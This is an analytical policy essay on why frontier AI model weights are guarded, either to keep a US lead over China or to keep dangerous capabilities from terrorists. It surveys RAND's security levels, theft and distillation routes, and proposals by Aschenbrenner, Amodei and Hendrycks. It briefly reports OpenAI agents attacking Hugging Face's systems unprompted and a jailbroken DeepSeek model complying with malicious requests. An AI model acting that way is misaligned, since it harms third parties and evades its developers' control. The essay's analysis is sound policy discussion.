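# Guarding AI Model Weights: Keeping a National Lead or Preventing Proliferation, and How Beijing Reads Each

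## Model weights, who might steal them, and two reasons for guarding them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A large language model is a very long calculation that converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of weights, and predicts the next word. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over enormous amounts of text, until the predictions are good. The finished weights are stored in files, which total terabytes for the largest models, and anyone who copies those files can run the model.

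Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keep the weights of their best models secret. Company officials, security researchers and people in the US government have argued for some years that ordinary commercial secrecy is not enough. One reason they give is that China might steal the weights and catch up with the United States. The other is that terrorists or criminals might steal them and use them to do terrible harm. Both reasons support much the same security measures, but they imply very different roles for China.

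### What a thief gets

The standard work on the subject is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to national security work, singled out the weights because they are the product of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive. It cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

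A thief skips all of that and, besides the weights, needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout of the model's calculations, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Those figures are out of date, but theft is attractive because a model costs much less to run than to make.

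The developer also can't supervise a stolen copy, because its filters and account monitoring run on its own servers. It can close a customer's account, but it has no access to a copy on someone else's machine and no way to know how many more exist. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

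Two things limit this threat. Terabytes of data are slow to move and hard to hide, so a defender can hinder theft by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A stolen model is also more useful to thieves with more computing power. A government with its own data centres could run many copies at once, while a gang renting a few servers could run only a few.

Distillation is a way to copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. Someone sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. The copy is imperfect, and making it takes chips and skilled staff, so distillation suits a rival company far better than a terrorist cell. RAND lists it among its 38 routes of attack because its study covers mimicry of weights as well as theft. The defences against the two have little in common, though. Screening customers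 and limiting their queries, for example, does not stop a bribed engineer from stealing the weights. The distinction also matters politically, because much of the quarrel between Washington and Beijing in 2026 has been over distillation. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had accused China-based companies of distilling American models.

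Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A Chinese ministry, a criminal gang and a university laboratory can all get the file on the same day. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies after release, and thinks developers should decide beforehand whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it.

### Who might try

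RAND sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the money, skill and infrastructure behind an operation. It also defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. For example, a system at SL3 can probably stop attackers up to OC3. Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | Some of the measures for staff and insiders |
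|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Regular compulsory training, drills |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | An insider-threat programme, fewer people with access to the weights |
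| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Intelligence agencies that can mount more than 100 such operations a year | A stronger insider-threat programme, occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations a leading power cares about most | Supervised access for everyone, personal protection for key people |

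RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a great power.

The most important dividing line here is between OC3 and OC4. Terrorists, gangs and angry employees are all at OC3 or below, while OC4 and OC5 are essentially governments. RAND found eight routes of attack that are probably out of reach for OC1 through OC3 but probably open to OC4 and OC5. A company that builds up to SL3 is defending itself against non-state actors (people or groups not acting for a government), and any further spending to reach SL4 is mostly for defense against states. A foreign observer could therefore learn something about whom a company fears from its security measures alone.

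That inference is loose for three reasons. First, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its September 2026 threat intelligence report that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers. If that continues, a company may need SL4 to stop a gang. Second, a state may fail to secure the weights it steals. RAND's examples of serious breaches include American intelligence agencies, and a model that leaked from a spy service to the open internet would be available to anyone. Third, groups outside government could also use some models to do great harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends security roughly at SL4 for any model that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons. The concern is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs,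 which need not belong to a government.

### What the companies say they can withstand

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being, and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security agencies. Its scale is still the common standard. The main addition came in July 2026, when *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to research know-how, which a visitor can pick up from a glance at a screen or a short conversation. The paper set out five parallel levels for know-how and left the levels for weights unchanged.

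In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a set of protections called ASL-3 for its model Claude Opus 4, and described them as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. Its 2026 *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In the roadmap, Anthropic treats the world's best-resourced attackers as a problem that may arrive later, and doubts that isolated networks, which are central to RAND's SL5, are feasible in the next year or two. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends SL4 to the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to following this recommendation on its own.

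Outside assessments reach a similar conclusion. On December 4, 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, according to two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. Faisal (2026) summarised the story in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, along with Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That objection is fair as to precision, but it does not undermine the main finding, because Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 had already placed sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The report added that no frontier developer meets that standard. OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Its rating rests on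 the two unnamed sources and on Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council, has studied how the two companies protect themselves, and told the newspaper that neither is fully at SL3.

It is unclear whether any organisation could do much better against a determined great power. RAND's SL5 measures include protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most secret intelligence. Yet The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, also from December 2026, relays a report that suspected Chinese hackers had got into classified systems at the CIA and FBI.

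If these ratings are right, the leading companies can already keep out, or nearly keep out, most of the non-state thieves on RAND's list, but they cannot reliably keep out China. Further security measures will therefore tend to look aimed at states, whatever reason the company or the government gives.

### Two reasons for the same lock

Under the lead-preservation framing, weights must be guarded so that the United States stays ahead of China. Under the nonproliferation framing, they must be guarded so that dangerous capabilities do not reach terrorists, criminals or other non-state actors. Many people hold both views, and many documents contain both, but the two differ in what would count as a failure.

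If a Chinese ministry copied the weights of a leading American model and then kept them perfectly secure, that would be close to the worst outcome for someone who cares about the American lead. Someone who cares about terrorists would object mainly because the ministry might later lose the weights or pass them on. If a Chinese company guarded its own weights more tightly, that would do nothing for the American lead, but it would help against terrorists as much as the same step in California would. A stolen model loses most of its competitive value once its developer has trained a much better one, but if it can help a small group make a pathogen, it can still do so years later.

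China's role therefore depends on its behavior only if the goal is nonproliferation. It could then be a thief, a careless holder or a partner, whereas a policy of keeping a national lead treats it as a rival whatever it does. Anthropic's policy includes an exemption that would make no sense if the goal were to stay ahead. Where AI can automate research in sensitive fields, the policy recommends defending against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime, but developers inside such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights".

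Most actual measures don't show which reason is behind them. A company vetting the staff who can reach the weights, for example, looks into each engineer's background, finances and foreign contacts. It also cuts the number with access, perhaps to the low tens, as some of RAND's experts urged (others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable). RAND lists bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates among the ways to get at weights. A company that fears China will say that a Chinese intelligence service could use any of these on its staff, while one that fears terrorists will say that an employee with debts or a grudge could sell the weights to a gang. Both companies can ask their staff the same questions and remove access from the same people.

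The people who recommend such measures often give both reasons together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who expect intensive vetting at the security levels meant to stop capable state adversaries, write that leaked know-how could erode technological leads and, in some cases, lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. The lead author of RAND's 2024 study has since urged a national sprint towards SL5 in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The essay appeals to America's strategic position and also warns that AI will make less-resourced attackers more dangerous.

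The details of a measure can still indicate which reason is behind it. Vetting people for debts and grievances fits either reason, but vetting them for Chinese nationality or relatives in China fits the first much better. Who does the vetting may matter too. In November 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI was among the companies recruiting from US intelligence, in its case reportedly from the CIA. An official in Beijing could reasonably take that as a sign of whom the company is guarding against, even if the company publicly mentioned only terrorists.

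Beijing, meaning China's party leadership and its ministries, may respond to the stated reason for guarding model weights or only to the act itself. State media, scholars and commentators may write something quite different from what officials think, so their reactions are a different kind of evidence. One argument is that the stated reason matters mostly to audiences at home. A government that wanted to hold China back could talk about terrorists just as easily as one that did not, and even honest precautions can alarm a rival, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. The other argument is that a government that openly says it guards its models to stay ahead reveals something about its aims, and may find it harder afterwards to ask its rival for help in keeping the same models away from terrorists.

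## Texts that guard weights to keep an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made probably the best-known case for guarding weights against China in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He approved of Washington's existing restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, but thought American companies were giving away something much more valuable.

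### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner starts by forecasting that AI companies will reach AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks) within the decade, possibly by 2027. Copies of such a model could then do AI research, with each improvement speeding up the next, until they produced superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people). He calls this phase an intelligence explosion. He expects superintelligence to decide military competition between states, so a lead of even a few months could give one state a decisive advantage.

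He took China seriously as a competitor. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, provided they kept their secrets. But he thought China might find it easier to build the largest data centres and might take fewer precautions, so it could still win if it matched their models.

Stealing the weights would let China catch up immediately. Aschenbrenner was not very worried about the theft of 2024's weights, because a stolen GPT-4 would have done little for China without the methods used to build it. He feared the theft of a model good enough to do AI research, just before the intelligence explosion began. China could then run that model on its own computers and start another intelligence explosion, however far behind it had been before the theft.

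In the short run, Aschenbrenner worried more about research methods, which he called algorithmic secrets. Better methods let a company reach the same result with less computing power, and he put the gain at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. A lab that kept its methods secret for two to four years would therefore be as well off as if it had 10 to 100 times as many chips. He guessed that export controls made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese labs. On these figures, a Chinese lab could cancel the effect of the controls by acquiring one year's worth of American methods, which Aschenbrenner thought it could pick up at parties in San Francisco.

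The next part of the argument concerns safety. With a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend an extra six months on alignment research (work on making AI do what its makers intend), or use its AI for defence after someone invented a new weapon of mass destruction. It could do neither with a lead of one or two months, because both countries would be racing through the most dangerous period without time to stop. Theft would therefore make the world less safe even if the United States still finished first.

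Aschenbrenner also names terrorists, North Korea, Russia and Iran as potential thieves, and warns that any weapons a superintelligence invented would spread to dozens of rogue states. In a footnote he points out that the United States tries hard to keep nuclear weapons from such states, even though it would still be ahead of them if they had a few. This is the nonproliferation framing, and it does not depend on a lead. He also wants tight security to contain an AI that its developers can no longer control. But he gives each of these reasons only a few lines, while he accuses American labs of handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party in his opening paragraph and repeats the accusation throughout.

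Aschenbrenner did not think companies could secure their weights alone. A security expert had told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its top priority, and that getting the odds down to single digits would more or less take a government project. Companies also had a commercial reason to hold back on security, since a lab that accepted a 10% slowdown for it would fall behind its competitors. Aschenbrenner argued that the country as a whole would do better to research at 90% of full speed and keep the resulting advantage over China than to go at full speed and have everything stolen. That works only if all the labs accept the slowdown together, which was another reason he looked to the government.

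Aschenbrenner cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a chain reaction. German physicists then got a wrong result for graphite, had no American figures to check it against, and turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believes doomed their project. This is a good example of secrecy working, but while Szilard appealed to fellow physicists, Aschenbrenner published his appeal on the open internet, where Chinese officials could read both the advice and the reason for it.

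He predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. That deadline has passed, and the public has no way to tell whether they did. When Anthropic explained in May 2026 why Chinese labs were still close behind, it cited talent, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because a company has reasons not to disclose its own leaks. Still, Chinese labs seem to have found ways to keep up that even the best security for weights would not have blocked.

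### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) set out a similar goal. Its first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

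Congress created the Commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. It can only advise, but all 12 members voted to approve the report, and they placed this proposal among the ten most important of their 32 recommendations. An official in Beijing would have had reason to take the proposal more seriously than a private citizen's essay, but less seriously than a law.

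The commissioners defined AGI loosely, as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet just the first half of that definition. The second half describes something closer to superintelligence, and a government that reached it before its rivals would gain far more than one that had automated ordinary office work.

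They asked Congress to give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts at a pace that fits "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". They also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the higher of the two priority ratings in American defence procurement, which puts orders for those items ahead of others.

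The commissioners wanted the United States to win a race, but the recommendation contains nothing about model weights, theft or security at AI companies. Their fourth recommendation proposed a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technologies, but they had export controls in mind. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, this omission makes the plan self-defeating, since none of the money matters if China can copy the finished weights. The original Manhattan Project is also an awkward model, because Soviet spies inside it passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow.

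The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the Commission for recommending a race on thin evidence that China was running one. The introduction to the report's executive summary adds little evidence. It lists AI alongside chips, aviation, batteries and robotics as industries in which China seeks global dominance, and does not mention AGI. A country can seek to dominate the AI industry by selling cheap models and putting them in factories, without a crash programme to build AGI. If China had no such programme in 2024, the commissioners were proposing to start the race themselves.

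### The lead in 2026

By 2026 senior American politicians routinely spoke of AI as a race for the lead. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Two days later Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the United States the superhero and China the supervillain. In September President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a conservative American publication. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to this belief, that the first country to reach AGI will use it to secure everything else.

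Anthropic has been the most active company in making the argument. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra testified for Anthropic before the Senate and faulted the Biden administration for not moving fast enough to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI" (Chhabra, 2025). His main point was that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important thing Washington could control. The company was still pressing for tighter export controls in July 2026, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

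Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, contains the fullest version of this argument. It describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and suppressed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, so China does not get the abilities of a new American model until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has done little, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems are spreading around the world.

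Anthropic gives several reasons for preferring a world where America has a long lead. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best AI for surveillance and repression, which until now have needed many human enforcers. It also expects AI to change the military balance within weeks of a new model's release. Its example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and combine software flaws on its own. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the party could have used it against American infrastructure.

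Anthropic's safety argument is much like Aschenbrenner's. If the two countries were nearly level, companies would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs currently take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models regardless of their position in the race, but they are not evidence that a longer American lead would make anyone in either country more careful.

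The company asks policymakers to act on chips and distillation and to promote American AI exports, but it asks for nothing on the theft of weights. The omission is strange, because three months later Anthropic conceded in its risk report that its safeguards did not cover the most sophisticated state hackers. Perhaps the company regards weight security as its own job and the rest as the government's. It may also think that chips matter more. A thief who copied the best American model would close the gap in models but would still have far fewer chips to run it on. Anthropic cites one estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

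Anthropic also dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest over who shapes the rules. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead to get through one dangerous period, whereas a lead in a contest that never ends gives the country behind no end date to wait for.

### Amodei's essay on slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been making the same case in his own name for some time. In *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), he wrote that his primary concern was authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States and using it to gain permanent military superiority or carry out deep repression. On September 12 he published an essay that proposed a new use for the American lead.

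In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. As recently as January, he had thought slowing down basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to.

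His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
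3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not come in strict order, but Amodei was clear that the United States should not lose its lead by following the plan. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), an essay by a writer on AI and education, summarizes his argument as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If they slow by more, Chinese projects overtake them, and Amodei fears that those projects would either lose control of their AI or use it to "militarily dominate democracies".

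The lead thus gives the country in front extra time to use. If American companies are eight months ahead, they can take six extra months over safety and still be two months ahead. If China steals their best model on the first day, they lose their lead in models and those six months with it. This is the strongest reason anyone has given for treating weight security as a safety measure, and it explains why Amodei, according to The Patriot Post, recommends more security around the latest models together with more export controls and a tougher effort against chip smuggling.

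The American lead is rather short for Amodei's purpose. He writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In May, Anthropic put the lead at several months or more and called such estimates uncertain. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped to secure by 2028, or Aschenbrenner's one or two years, would be about enough, but as of September 2026 the United States did not have a lead that long. It would either have to lengthen its lead first, while AI kept accelerating, or need China to slow down too.

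That makes verification crucial. Amodei thinks any international agreement must be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic, because a country that secretly broke a broad agreement could tip the balance of power. His embedded evaluators, which he compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, are meant to solve this problem among companies. But the proposal is in tension with weight security, because it would put more people near the weights when security experts want fewer. With good access controls, an evaluator can study how a company trains its models without being able to copy the files. If the evaluators ever had to satisfy Beijing, some would presumably have to be people Beijing trusted, and the problem would become much harder.

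### What a lead buys

A lead plausibly makes it easier to be cautious. A company far ahead of its rivals can delay a release to finish testing, and a government can regulate without fearing that it will let a rival get ahead. But a country with a lead may not use it this way. The United States was ahead throughout the period when these texts were written. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, drew the opposite conclusion to Amodei's, warning that any policy that slowed American releases even by a month could add to the risk of losing the lead. President Trump, asked about slowing down, said that America was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way. A politician who thinks of the lead as something to protect will see every month of caution as a loss, and having a lead doesn't determine how much of it to give up for caution.

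A lead over China also does not reduce competition among American labs. Amodei himself blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom", and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would compete just as hard if no Chinese lab existed. His plan therefore needs companies in democracies to coordinate.

The argument can be defended by measuring the lead in computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack's paper for the research organisation Forethought, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, and that a few months of research matter much less. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. It can also put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. On this view the United States could slow down and lose little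 speed overall. If Parrack is right, a stolen model would also do less damage than Aschenbrenner feared, because China could run far fewer copies of it. The advantage could fail, in Parrack's account, if China pooled its chips when American companies could not, or if export controls broke down. The argument suggests that caution would sacrifice little, but it depends on keeping China short of chips, which is a more visible and provocative policy than securing model weights.

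The main objection to all of this is that a country that announces it means to stay ahead gives its rival a reason to hurry. Bauschard says an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had already made a similar objection to an AGI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

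Aschenbrenner's own essay gives the objection some support. He calls it a "saving grace" that the Chinese leadership had probably not yet understood how important AGI would be, and so had not committed its best spies to stealing it. American security only had to keep ahead of the effort China was actually making. If so, it was risky to publish a widely read essay telling Americans that AGI would decide the next war, and an official call for a Manhattan Project was even riskier.

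Anthropic's partial answer is that China was competing anyway. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the United States restricted chip sales, and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. This shows that American statements did not create China's ambition, but they may still have affected its speed or direction, since a country can build up a chip industry without any interest in superintelligence. The objection was probably strongest in 2024, when the Chinese leadership may still have been undecided about AGI. By late 2026 Chinese labs were competing near the frontier and would have learned little from one more American speech about winning. Nobody has measured how many months of Chinese progress such statements have caused, so it is impossible to say whether they have lost more time than they have gained.

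Statements about keeping the lead may harm negotiations more than they affect the pace of the race. Amodei's third step needs China's consent. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that the United States should be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal, but that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, which is what a policy of keeping the lead offers. In a letter to the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser called it unrealistic to describe China as a "grave danger" and then expect it at the negotiating table. A DeepSeek researcher's blog post, which Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, gave distrust of Anthropic as a reason to keep frontier AI open and cheap.

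The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to democracies setting the rules alone, arguing that a biological weapon made with AI would threaten people whatever their government, and that a closed coalition will struggle with verification and legitimacy. Amodei could reply that a coalition of democracies is easier to form, but that coalition would still have to persuade outsiders later to accept rules they had no part in writing.

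Events in autumn 2026 partly support each side. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that Washington should maintain export controls while seeking coordination with China. He also applauded the White House for steps it had taken during a state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Months of talk about superheroes and winning had not prevented those steps. But a hotline is a narrow kind of agreement in which cheating would not be a catastrophe, and it requires neither country to slow down or give up its place in the race.

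## Texts that guard weights against terrorists and criminals

Aschenbrenner wrote only a few lines about terrorists in a long argument about China. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made terrorists the main reason for guarding weights, and thought that trying to keep the weights from China would be futile and possibly dangerous. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data.

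### Keeping AI from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments can deter one another with threats, but terrorists are less predictable, so states have to limit what terrorists are able to do. Even states that distrust each other share this interest. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States started the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for similar cooperation on AI, and think China may start treating advanced chips like fissile material if the United States does.

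These texts propose controls on chips, weights and model behaviour. Chip tracking would let governments locate every advanced chip. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also work out its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks. That is enough to identify the country, so the chip could switch itself off if someone had moved it across a forbidden border.

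Companies would protect weights and research ideas by giving access only to staff who need it and watching for insider threats. Governments would help them vet recruits and share intelligence on attackers' methods. Companies could also announce that they had hidden backdoors in their weights. Even if this were a bluff, a thief would have to worry that the stolen model contained a backdoor. Under the proposal, states would also agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

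Safeguards on the models address misuse by people who can open an account and so don't need to steal the weights. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities, so that a virologist with a legitimate project gets help that an anonymous stranger would not. The paper also recommends government stress tests and legal liability for developers whose models help someone cause great harm.

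The proposal sets an unusually low security target. It calls for weights to be safe from well-resourced terrorist organisations and from insiders with ideological motives, which is roughly RAND's SL3. It rejects anything more ambitious under the heading "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible", because closing every route of espionage could take years and American companies would lose many of their best people. At most of these companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. The proposal also argues that publishing the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because nobody can take a published model back from terrorists.

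### What the same authors propose for China

For rival states, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence and competition. They call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, the others would sabotage its project. They would start with espionage, move on to covert tampering with weights or training runs, and then openly attack data centres and power plants, at first with software and in the worst case with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues believe states already deter each other this way, because data centres are easy to damage and very hard to protect.

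Their sample ladder of escalation lists the theft of weights among the covert acts of sabotage, so they expect great powers to steal from each other, which fits their modest security target. They also list a higher risk of escalation among the drawbacks of superpower-proof security, presumably because a state that can't see into a rival's project may attack it on suspicion.

The competitive part of the strategy is more conventional. It calls for the United States to make advanced chips at home, build drones and bring AI into its armed forces. One of its stated goals is to "ensure that the broader Western world remains at the forefront". This is the language of preserving a lead, though the same paper also contains the clearest statement of the nonproliferation case.

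A Chinese reader could separate the paper's proposal on weights from the rest fairly easily. The proposal aims for security that Chinese intelligence services could probably overcome, and the paper advises superpowers not to try to be "the only state with capable AIs". An official in Beijing could partly check this by looking at whether American companies stopped at SL3.

The proposal on chips is much harder to separate from the aim of keeping a national lead. The paper's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China, and it involves no terrorists. A gang needs only a few chips to run a stolen model, so a system that tracks every advanced chip would restrain a country far more than it would a gang. It would also give each government a list of the other's data centres, and the paper has just explained why governments may want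 to sabotage those. The concern about terrorism may be entirely sincere, but an official whom Washington asked to join such a system would have good reason to think about its other uses.

The paper's term "rogue actors" is broader than non-state actors because it includes small pariah states as well as terrorist groups. The paper also compares its three-part strategy to the Cold War combination of deterrence, nonproliferation and containment, in which competition with China corresponds to containment. A Chinese scholar, Qi Haotian, also used the word "containment" in a reply to Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*. Qi agreed that both countries need to stop such groups from misusing AI, but warned that a narrow focus on restriction or containment could widen technology gaps between countries.

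### Amodei's two threats

In late July 2026, Dario Amodei distinguished more sharply between China and terrorists than Hendrycks and colleagues had, during a dispute over Kimi K3. This open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was considering action against open models, and dozens of companies signed a letter urging it not to restrict them. Anthropic did not sign, and critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business.

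Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website, denying that he had ever advocated a ban. His main concern was authoritarian governments with better AI than America's. His "secondary concern" was the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and models that do not behave as their makers intend.

Amodei argued that open weights are irrelevant to the danger from governments, since the worst case might be a model that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry. But open weights may well increase the danger of misuse, because a developer has no more control over a published model than over a stolen one.

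| Measure | Effect on authoritarian governments | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China | The most direct way to stop China building more powerful models than the United States | Some indirect help, since it hampers the training of models beyond the reach of US law |
| Stopping large-scale distillation | Makes it harder for Chinese models to come within a few months of American ones | Amodei claims none |
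| Compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed | Amodei claims none | The best way to find dangerous abilities before release |
| Banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models (which he opposes) | No help, since what US companies use makes no difference | No help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses |

As in Anthropic's policy paper from May, none of the three measures Amodei supports deals with the theft of weights. Two are mainly meant to hold China back, and the third, testing, is mainly about misuse. Amodei wrote that the tests would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree to them. He thought this might be possible because China has its own interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

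This shows which measure serves which purpose. Beijing could accept the tests and keep fighting the chip controls, without having to wonder whether the tests were really about chips. But having been candid, Amodei cannot present the chip controls as a precaution against terrorists. He would also be asking for China's help with his lesser worry while working against China on his greater one.

### The reasons Washington has given

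The US government has twice used export controls on AI models themselves, with reasons that are harder to sort than Amodei's.

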